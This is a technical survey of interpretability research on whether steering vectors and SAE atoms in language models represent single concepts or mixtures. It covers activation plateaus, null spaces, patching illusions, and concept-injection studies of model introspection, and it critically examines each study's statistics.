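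Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, gradually changed one activation in GPT-2 Large into another and recorded the effect at every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. These results suggest that the MLP blocks are mainly responsible for the plateaus. The result could have been different, because attention is also nonlinear and therefore capable of producing plateaus.

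SAE atoms don't seem to capture this structure. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding up atoms. With suitable choices of atoms and strengths, the artificial activations resembled real ones in tests of sensitivity, but they lacked the plateaus found around real ones. If an activation were only a sparse sum of atoms, a realistic sum should have behaved like a real activation. But the artificial sums could have combined atoms that never occur together in text, so this isn't decisive evidence against the atoms themselves.

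### Basins and the barriers between them

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (October 2026) studied plateaus in more detail in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They drew a circle through a pair of activations and passed every point on it through several layers of the model. They found barriers, where the layers pushed neighbouring points apart, and basins, where the layers kept points close together.

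Pairs of activations from real text were usually in separate basins with a barrier between. Artificial pairs generally shared one basin, even when the researchers drew them from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Barrier height separated real from artificial pairs almost perfectly, with a score of 0.94 to 1.00 depending on the model (0.5 is chance). PCA uses only the mean and covariance, so it couldn't have detected this difference.

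Some basins correspond to recognisable behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lay in different basins along the "refusal" vector. Pushing a single token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. Finlayson and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token to place its activation in the middle of the next basin. On web text, this method produced 77.9% Chinese tokens, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength.

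This is good evidence that the basins matter for the model's behaviour. But it doesn't show that the "refusal" vector is pure, since a mixed vector could move the activation into the same basin.

### Pure directions against mixtures

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran the most direct test so far of whether models respond differently to pure and mixed vectors. They took pairs of vectors, such as those for wealth and gender, and measured how far they had to rotate an activation before it left its plateau, using each vector alone and mixtures of the two in various proportions.

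If $u$ and $v$ are the amounts of the two vectors at the edge of the plateau, and $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the amounts needed when each acts alone, the measurements fit the curve

$$\left(\frac{u}{u_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{v}{v_1}\right)^p = 1.$$

The exponent $p$ shows how mixtures compare with the original vectors. Here is how far we would have to move from the origin, in our colour and shape plane, before three simple kinds of reader responded:

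| Reader | Red alone | Equal mixture of red and square | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gate: max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Responds once the distance exceeds 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate gates with thresholds: max(0, *x* − 1) and max(0, *y* − 1) | 1 | 1.41 | Infinite |

An exponent above 2 means the model is more sensitive to the original vectors than to mixtures of them. An exponent of exactly 2 gives a sum of squares, which favours neither the original axes nor rotated ones once we allow for their different sensitivities.

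Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested several types of vector in Gemma 2 9B. They made the perturbations near the start of the network and measured the effect near the end:

| Type of vector | Mean *p* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of means for concepts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active SAE atoms | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Vectors chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
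| Differences between random sets of activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The concept vectors covered 14 contrasts such as gender and honesty, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The most important comparison is with random differences, because they come from the same kind of calculation but don't stand for a concept. The result for concept vectors also held in five other models and with other layers and measures. When the researchers gradually rotated the concept vectors towards random directions, the exponent fell to about 2.

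Language models do respond differently to some labelled vectors than to mixtures of them, which a linear reader cannot do, but the effect is small. If a model is equally sensitive to two vectors, an exponent of 2.42 means that an equal mixture needs a push about 6% larger than either vector alone. With fully independent thresholds, the push would have to be 41% larger.

One reason could be that the vectors only roughly match the directions the model uses. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The results for language models are therefore compatible with a much stronger preference for directions that nobody has found yet, but also with a weak preference for the directions we have.

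A high exponent isn't enough to show that a vector is pure. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The test also compares a vector only with mixtures of itself and one other vector. If the model has a separate threshold for Einstein, the "Einstein" vector could have a high exponent even if the concept has several parts.

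A low exponent doesn't show that a vector is mixed, either. Without thresholds, our original separate gates output *x* and *y* when both are positive. The size of the change in these outputs is $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, so *p* is 2 even though the network processes colour and shape separately.

Pairs such as "young" and "dog" would be an interesting case for the test. A network may have readers for puppies in particular, which would make it more sensitive to the mixture than to either part. We would then expect an exponent below 2, as with the joint gate.

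### Interactions between SAE atoms

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure interactions in language models more directly. For each prompt, they remove different subsets of the 16 SAE atoms with the largest coefficients from the activation. They check how well the atoms' separate effects predict the combined effect on the model's output. Their measure, the first-order residual, is the share of the variation in the output that no sum of separate effects can explain.

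The residual is zero for a linear reader, with or without a constant offset. Our joint gate outputs 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the four combinations of red and square. The best prediction from the separate effects of red and square explains two thirds of the variation in these outputs. The residual is the remaining third, so even a perfect "and" can look mostly like a sum by this measure.

Ma and colleagues studied behaviours such as copying text and making verbs agree with their subjects. The typical residual was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, though it was often small. In all 18 comparisons, the atoms had lower residuals than rotated versions that span the same 16-dimensional space and have the same total. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, for example, the residual was 0.02 for the atoms and 0.12 for the rotated versions.

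This means that SAE atoms come closer to having separate effects on the rest of the network than arbitrary combinations of atoms do. This might be partly because removing such a combination leaves a less natural activation than removing an atom does.

The residuals also tended to be lower in later layers, for both the atoms and their rotated versions. We would expect this if the remaining layers produce many of the interactions, since fewer layers remain after a later one.

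Even when the residual is low, an atom may itself be a sum of smaller parts that don't interact. For example, if three atoms have separate effects and we merge two of them into one vector, the merged vector and the third atom will still have separate effects.

The interactions were much larger for steering. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and measured their effect on the answers to 1,400 exam questions. For combinations they hadn't used for fitting, predictions based on the vectors' separate effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Allowing for interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%. So knowing what each vector does by itself isn't always enough to predict reliably what their sum will do.

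## Different vectors with the same effect

Two vectors can point in very different directions and still steer a model in the same way. So one might be pure and the other mixed, even though the model behaves the same with either.

### Directions that a reader ignores

Suppose a linear reader in our colour and shape example outputs only the colour coordinate. Adding any of (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, −5) to an activation raises the output by 1, because the output doesn't depend on shape. The directions that don't change a linear reader's output make up its null space, which here is the shape axis.

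Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to all the layers that come after a steering vector. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A language model outputs a list of scores, called logits, with one for each token it could produce next. If we add a small enough vector $\alpha v$ to the activation $h$, the logits change roughly linearly, so $o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$, where $J$ is the Jacobian at $h$.
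2. Suppose $J$ has a null space, and take any vector $v_0$ in it, so that $Jv_0 = 0$.
3. Then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so $v + v_0$ changes the logits in the same way as $v$, whatever the strength $\alpha$.
4. The same is true of $v + \beta v_0$ for every number $\beta$, and these vectors generally all point in different directions. The model's outputs therefore can't show which of them is the real "formality" vector.

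The second step may not hold. The null space has $d - \text{rank}(J)$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation. $J$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary, so it has many more rows than columns and could easily have rank $d$. In that case, its null space contains only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank, which ignores directions with very small effects, is often much lower. But that shows only that the vectors have nearly the same effect.

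To estimate how many directions matter, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations from 200 prompts. These varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 of the 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. However, a model could be very sensitive to a direction along which its activations hardly ever vary, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions of variation are the ones that matter. Also, with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts couldn't have revealed variation along more than 199 dimensions.

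### Tests on Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their conclusion on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means $v$ from 50 pairs of prompts, steered the model with it, and had a classifier score the outputs. They then added a random perpendicular vector to $v$ and steered again. They compared the scores using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average *d* was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. In a larger test with 50 random directions per trait, the averages for the ten combinations of trait and model ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and three were above 0.2.

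They also compared $v$ with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but Cohen's *d* was below 0.27 for every trait.

Two vectors that both did nothing would pass these tests too, so we need to know how much $v$ changed the outputs by itself. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that $v$ reliably shifted the outputs in the intended direction, and they plot the trait scores at several strengths, but none of their tables gives the size of the shift. A *d* of 0.12 is negligible if the shift was ten times as large, but not if it was about the same size.

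The most striking pair is for sentiment in Llama, with a cosine of −0.54 and a *d* of 0.19. If the two vectors have the same length, the second equals −0.54 times the first plus 0.84 times a perpendicular vector $w$ of that length. For both to have the same linear effect, $w$ would need about 1.8 times the effect of the first vector. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector in the pair had much effect on sentiment.

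The size of the random vectors matters as well. In the main test they had length 1, but Venkatesh and Kurapath don't state the length of $v$. If $v$ had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and we would expect the same behaviour whether or not there is a null space.

A further test used perpendicular vectors with the same length as $v$ and measured the logits directly. Adding one of these vectors changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as adding $v$ did. A vector in the null space would not have changed them.

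Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, dividing the change from adding a perpendicular vector by the change from replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length. They get ratios between 0.47 and 0.73, and take ratios below 1 as support for equivalence. But replacing $v$ changes the vector by about √2 times as much, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the model were equally sensitive in every direction. All five ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73. The ratios for Llama are lower, as we would expect if $v$ has more effect than a random vector of the same length.

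So the perpendicular vectors changed the outputs a lot, but may not have changed the traits. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare $v$ to a steady wind and the perpendicular part to turbulence, whose effects on a trait average out. If this is right, the vectors are equivalent only in their effect on that trait. For example, a formality classifier might give the same score to two texts on different subjects.

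Even for traits, the equivalence didn't always hold. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison on several kinds of prompt, Cohen's *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attributed this to the classifiers' scores varying more for such complex traits. But *d* is the difference between the mean scores divided by their spread, so more variable scores should make *d* smaller for a given difference.

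Better evidence that different vectors can steer equally well comes from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025). Braun made vectors for 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour, using seven types of prompt. Vectors from different types of prompt pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly overall, and they tended to work well on the same datasets. Steering had a positive effect on average, so the vectors weren't similar merely because they all failed. But similar overall performance doesn't show that each vector had the same effect on each input.

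### Whether one null space serves every prompt

The Jacobian depends on the activation, so a direction that has no effect for one prompt can matter for another. In the network with separate gates, max(0, *x*) for colour and max(0, *y*) for shape, the shape gate is off at the red circle, (1, −1), so small changes in shape have no effect there. At the blue square, (−1, 1), the colour gate is off, so small changes in colour have no effect. The Jacobian has a null space at each object, but the two null spaces have no direction in common.

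For a steering vector to have equivalents that work on all prompts, the null spaces for all prompts must overlap. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that they do, because the model's weights determine which directions it ignores and the weights are the same for every prompt. But the weights are also the same for every object in our example. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't directly test their assumption that the null spaces overlap.

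Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small for directions that all later components ignore. They found none after layer 8, even when they considered only the query matrices of later attention heads. This counts against an exact null space shared by all inputs, but the model could still be very insensitive to some directions.

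Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a definition that makes the dependence on inputs explicit. If $\psi$ is the rest of the network and $X$ is a set of activations, the behavioural null space is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}.$$

This set doesn't rely on a linear approximation, and it can only shrink as we add activations to $X$. For example, the joint gate max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) outputs 0 for a blue circle, and still outputs 0 if we make the circle red by adding (2, 0). If we tested only blue circles, we would conclude that (2, 0) does nothing. But adding it to a blue square gives a red square and changes the output from 0 to 1.

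Grant and colleagues call such effects dormant behavioural changes. In one of their small networks, an intervention meant to change the answer from B to A works when a context input is 0.5. When that input is 0.9, the intervention gives C, although the input wouldn't produce C by itself. We can't test every context, so experiments can show that two vectors differ but not that they are always equivalent.

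### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

In 2024, a researcher found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a small language model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, write code. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so the vectors took up more than a third of the available perpendicular directions.

The first vector had length 7 and made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. The researcher then trained a second vector to produce the same activations at layer 16, keeping it perpendicular to the first. Each further vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The researcher trained the vectors on a single prompt, but they also worked on other prompts. The new vectors had lengths of about 20, and the ones the researcher scaled down to 7 stopped working.

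A natural explanation is that there is one true "code" direction and each vector points slightly towards it. Perpendicular vectors can do this, just as the three edges that meet at the corner of a cube all point partly towards the opposite corner. But there is a limit to how much 800 of them can share. If $u_1, \dots, u_{800}$ are the vectors scaled to length 1 and $c$ is any direction of length 1, then

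$$\sum_{i=1}^{800} (u_i \cdot c)^2 \le 1.$$

This is because the squared cosines between $c$ and a full set of perpendicular axes add up to 1, and the 800 vectors are only part of such a set. Their root mean square cosine with $c$ is therefore at most 1/√800, or 0.035. For random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, it is 1/√2048, or 0.022.

So a vector of length 20 would typically push the activation along the "code" direction by at most 0.7, compared with 0.44 for a random vector of the same length. If a push of 0.7 were enough, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also make the model write code. In a follow-up check, the coding vectors led to nearly parallel activations at layer 16, while random vectors led to much less similar ones. This makes the shared direction less likely, although a fair comparison would need random vectors of the same length.

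The average of the first 20 new vectors didn't make the model write code. It should have if all that mattered was the vectors' typical push along a shared direction, because averaging would preserve that push and shrink everything else. The average of *n* perpendicular vectors of length 20 has a length of 20/√*n*, which is 4.5 for 20 vectors. When the researcher multiplied the average by √*n* to restore the original length, the model wrote code again.

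The average and its rescaled version point in the same direction, so length evidently matters. A nonlinear reader could behave this way. For example, one might measure the length of a steering vector's component in an 800-dimensional subspace and respond if it is above 15. It would respond to any vector of length 20 in the subspace, including a rescaled average, but not to the average itself. It would usually not respond to random vectors of length 20 either, because their components in the subspace would be only about 12.5 long. This is only an illustration, and it doesn't explain why the first vector works at length 7. It also predicts that subtracting the vectors would produce code, which would be easy to check.

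Several other explanations are possible:

- **Redundancy:** The model might store a common feature like "code" along many directions, so that it can use whichever interferes least with the other features present. But it is hard to see why it would need 800.
- **Different contents:** Each vector might stand for a different token that is common in code, and the model might then continue in the same style. This explanation originally seemed to fit the failure of the averages, but the success of the rescaled averages makes it less convincing.
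- **Artificial inputs:** The vectors might exploit responses that never occur in normal use. Their large lengths suggest this, but training didn't penalise length, so shorter vectors might exist. The fact that the vectors work on other prompts is some evidence against it.

It is also unsurprising that different activations at layer 8 can become similar by layer 16, because the layers in between are nonlinear and the researcher trained the vectors to have this effect. This might explain how the vectors work, but it doesn't explain why there are so many.

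Whether the vectors are pure depends on which of these explanations is right. If the model stores "code" redundantly, there could be hundreds of pure vectors for one concept. If each vector stands for a different token, they could all be pure but stand for different concepts. If the vectors are artificial, perhaps none of them stands for anything, even though each reliably makes the model write code.

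### The patching illusion

An earlier dispute concerned subspace patching, which changes how far an activation points along some direction to match its value on another input, rather than adding a fixed vector. The question was whether getting the expected change in the model's output shows that the direction represents whatever differs between the inputs.

Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong with a tiny network. It turns an input *x* into three hidden units, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals *x*. Nothing reads the first unit, and the second is always 0, so the third unit seems to carry the signal. Here is what happens when the input is 1 and we patch in values from an input of 5:

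| Direction patched | Hidden units after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction mixes a unit that has no effect on the output with one that never varies, but patching this direction works as well as patching the third unit. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second lets that difference affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

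Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences such as one in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody. The right answer there is "Mary". They searched the hidden units of one MLP block for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part in the null space of the block's output weights. Patching all the hidden units at once strengthened the preference by 8%. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it, and by 127.5% after a similar removal.

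Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these are facts about the geometry of representations, not illusions. They show that even the third unit of the tiny network fails the test. If we remove the part of its direction in the null space, patching raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6. If we rescale what remains to length 1 before patching, both directions give 5. So in this network, the test doesn't favour the third unit, with or without rescaling.

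Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the real and illusory directions, so the roles depend on the choice of basis. They still think the label "illusory" is justified for language models, because the rotation would have to combine an MLP block's hidden units with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network. That seems a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, since patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that even a partial shift matters, because several components can contribute to one answer.

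Because different vectors can have the same effect, a successful intervention is not enough to infer that a vector is pure. In the tiny network, a mixture of two units passes the same test as a single unit.

### Concepts whose direction depends on the input

Conversely, one concept can need different vectors for different inputs. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, "one day later" is a step around it. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in almost the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday. The steps from all seven days average to exactly zero, even though "one day later" is a clear concept.

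In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a vector's direction depends on the questions and instructions used to produce it. They tested 20 concepts, such as humour and hedging, in three language models. For each concept, they applied five pairs of contrasting instructions to 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors at every layer. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction and the instructions for 16%. The rest depended on the particular combination of question and instructions.

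The 42% figure somewhat overstates the effect. With only five vectors per question, the question would appear to explain about 20% of the variation from random noise alone. But noise wouldn't explain why the same concepts tended to depend on the question in all three models.

Robertson and colleagues also define a concept's granularity as the average cosine similarity between vectors for the same question, divided by the average for all pairs. Concepts with higher granularity tended to be harder to steer with a single vector (a correlation of −0.46 with the best score found). But in Gemma 3 27B, granularity ranged from 0.73 to 1.18, so even for the concept with the highest score, vectors for the same question were only slightly more alike than vectors in general.

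A useful single vector often existed anyway, and Robertson and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is finding the right layer and strength for it. Such a vector may be a compromise between several directions, each of which suits some questions better. It would then be a mixture of vectors for the same concept, so it wouldn't count as a mixed vector in the sense used here, which requires different concepts.

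### Classes of equivalent vectors

If many vectors do the same job, perhaps we should treat the whole set as the unit. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the vectors with the same linear effect as $v$ as an equivalence class,

$$[v] = v + \ker(J),$$

which contains every sum of $v$ and a vector from the null space. The individual vectors would then be different ways of writing the same thing, as ½ and 2/4 are different ways of writing the same number.

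This would remove some spurious mixtures. Suppose a "formality" vector includes a component for Germany that no later layer responds to. The vector is mixed, but its class also contains a vector without that component, and both have the same effect on the model.

However, we would still have to ask whether the class for "formality" stands for one concept or several, because we can split a class into a sum of others, just as we can with a vector. We can add and scale classes, since $[a] + [b] = [a+b]$, so they form a vector space with as many dimensions as the rank of $J$. If the rank is at least two, every class is a sum of other classes in infinitely many ways.

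Experiments also don't sort vectors into exact equivalence classes. If *A* is equivalent to *B* and *B* to *C*, then *A* must be equivalent to *C*. A threshold like "Cohen's *d* below 0.2" doesn't guarantee this, because many small differences can add up to a large one. The coding vectors don't fit the definition either. Any average of vectors in $v + \ker(J)$ is also in that set, so the average of 20 coding vectors should have made the model write code, but it didn't.

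Grouping vectors by their effect on the final output can also put together vectors that the network processes separately. Suppose our separate colour and shape gates both feed an alarm that goes off for anything red or square. Making a blue circle red has the same effect on the alarm as making it square, but the two changes are perpendicular, activate different neurons, and correspond to different concepts. Grant and colleagues similarly argue that an intervention that is harmless to a claim about the whole computation may still undermine a claim about the steps within it.

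To avoid this, we could require equivalent vectors to work through the same mechanism. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared vectors for the same behaviour from three training methods. For each vector, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that could reproduce at least 85% of the steering effect. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%, and each circuit worked well for the other vectors. Random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

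This is good evidence that the vectors act through much of the same mechanism, but they may not be equivalent. Two vectors can send different information through the same connections, because each connection carries a vector rather than a single number. The vectors may also share a component that produces most of the effect. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.32 with some direction and nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is about 0.10. We could test this by removing the shared component and steering with what remains.

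If two vectors had the same effect on every output in every context, nothing the model wrote, including its answers to questions about its own activations, could distinguish them.

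## Whether a model can report what a vector contains

A network can process two vectors differently without being able to report the difference. The network with separate gates for colour and shape treats the red square as two things, but it has no output that gives the number of things. Similarly, people can often tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. The experiments on interaction terms and plateaus were about how networks process vectors. Language models can also answer questions, so we can ask them what a vector contains.

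Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured the gap between the information in a model's activations and what the model can report. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations for one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens of text, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. So activations can contain information that the model can't yet report, and a wrong answer doesn't show that the information is missing.

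### Concept injection

In concept injection, researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything and, if so, what. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked whether it detected one. The vectors were for 50 random words, each made from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word.

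A trial counted as a success only if the response was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before the first mention of the concept. The order matters because a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write about bread, and a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

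Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models reported one. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal". In one typical failure, Lindsey injected "oceans", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so the 20% figure may be out of date.

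### Random and negated vectors

Lindsey also injected vectors that don't stand for a known concept. Random vectors affected the reports only once they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that worked well for concepts. Even then, the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Negated concept vectors, which point in the opposite direction, were about as effective as the originals at strength 4. The words the model named in these trials, such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern.

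The result for random vectors does not show that the model can distinguish pure vectors from mixed ones. A random vector in thousands of dimensions has a small cosine similarity with almost every concept vector, so we can think of it as a mixture of thousands of concepts in tiny amounts. The sum of two perpendicular concept vectors of equal length, however, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them. A model could easily respond strongly to this sum even if it doesn't respond to a random vector.

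The result for negated vectors suggests that a model can report a vector that doesn't stand for a nameable concept. Lindsey's "bread" vector is the activation for bread minus the average for other words, so its negative is the average for other words minus the activation for bread, which has no obvious meaning. The model could still be sensitive to purity, because a vector and its negative lie on the same line, and a detector for pure lines would respond to both.

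*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides more direct evidence about mixtures. Its experiments on Gemma3-27B used 500 concepts, 242 of which the model detected fairly often. For 1,000 pairs of these, the researchers injected the difference between the two concept vectors, in both directions. A difference such as "bread" minus "justice" is a mixed vector. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model detected both the difference and its negative, so it doesn't need a pure vector to report an injection. But the experiment measured only detection, so we don't know whether the model would have described these vectors differently from single concepts.

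Later studies also show that the response to random vectors depends on the set-up. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a vector at one of ten marked positions in a text and asked three models to identify the position, with "none" as another option. With concept vectors, the models averaged between 44% and 66% correct. With random vectors of the same length, they scored below the 10% expected from picking a position at random. But Zou and colleagues had chosen the layer, strength and concepts to work well with concept vectors.

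Rubin and colleagues used concept vectors in half of their trials and random vectors in the other half, all four times as long as a typical activation. The finished base model was right 89.6% of the time overall, so it must have been right on at least 79% of the trials with random vectors. A model can therefore locate random vectors if they are large enough.

### Whether injection only disturbs the answer

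A model that answers "yes" may not have noticed anything, because adding a large vector could simply make "yes" more likely. According to Zou and colleagues, Hahami and colleagues found in 2025 that injection shifts models towards answering "yes", and that this explains part of their apparent success on yes-or-no questions.

As the simplest control, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model didn't say "yes" more often. The model might also say yes because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, so Lindsey tried a prompt that invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate over 50 trials was 18%, about the same as before.

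Easy questions may be too weak a control, because the model answers them with such high confidence. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on harder ones. With a prompt that explained how introspection might work, injection raised the probability of "yes" on the question about injected thoughts from 0.8% to 39.9%. On easy factual questions, that probability changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. But on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it changed more than on the question about injection. So injection seems to disturb answers in which the model has low confidence, and its answer about injected thoughts could well be one of them.

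Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, about their own injected thoughts. As a closely matched control, they also asked whether a researcher had injected thoughts into a different model. At many layers, injection produced as many yeses to the control question as to the original. They now consider their analysis of this control in an earlier version of the paper incomplete. At other layers, injection produced clearly more yeses to the question about the model itself. Even there, at one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for its own injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the effect is real at those layers.

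Tasks in which the model must locate the injection are less vulnerable to this objection, because a general tendency to say yes doesn't help a model choose among ten positions. In Zou and colleagues' task, performance stayed well above chance when they shuffled the position labels. They also scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't have used its own text as a clue.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even if a model does detect something, it may be detecting only that something is odd. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had otherwise reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When Singh and colleagues offered "textual manipulation" as a third option,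 neither model could reliably distinguish these trials from those with injected activations.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way. This is partly a dispute about the word "introspection". The objection matters for mixtures whatever we call the ability, because a detector of general oddness could respond in the same way to "bread", to "justice" and to their sum.

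### Noticing something without knowing what

A model that can't tell which concept a vector stands for probably can't tell how many it stands for. Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that models detect that a vector was injected without access to the concept it stands for. They used 821 concepts and excluded incoherent responses. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of cases. Llama had a similar gap between detecting and naming.

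Their argument relies on four observations:

- Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, we would expect wrong guesses to be related to it.
- When the researchers made the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. At every layer, naming rose more than detection.
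- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response. Correct ones appeared later, after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

All of this is consistent with the model first detecting an anomaly and then guessing what the vector contains. If the injection continues while the model writes, ordinary steering may push it towards the right word.

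Results from other models are harder to explain this way. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then asked the model to choose the concept from a numbered list of nine. Perfect answers would carry log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of information about the concept. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, about as much as narrowing nine options down to three. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

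However, the prompt that gave 1.66 bits used poetic language, and the prompts that described the injection accurately gave between 0.61 and 1.05 bits. The researchers also read the answers from a layer just before the end, by applying the model's output step early, and the signal weakened in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald add that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising that an injection caused them.

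*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) compares naming with ordinary steering in six models that process both images and text. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection, named the concept as something it had thought, and didn't also claim to have seen it in the image. Gemma-3-27B succeeded in 38% of trials at its best layer and falsely reported an injection in three of 972 trials without one. It also named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when the injection merely steered it. No other model that could follow the steering prompt showed this difference. Models may therefore differ in their access to content, and the failures of Qwen and Llama don't show that every model lacks it.

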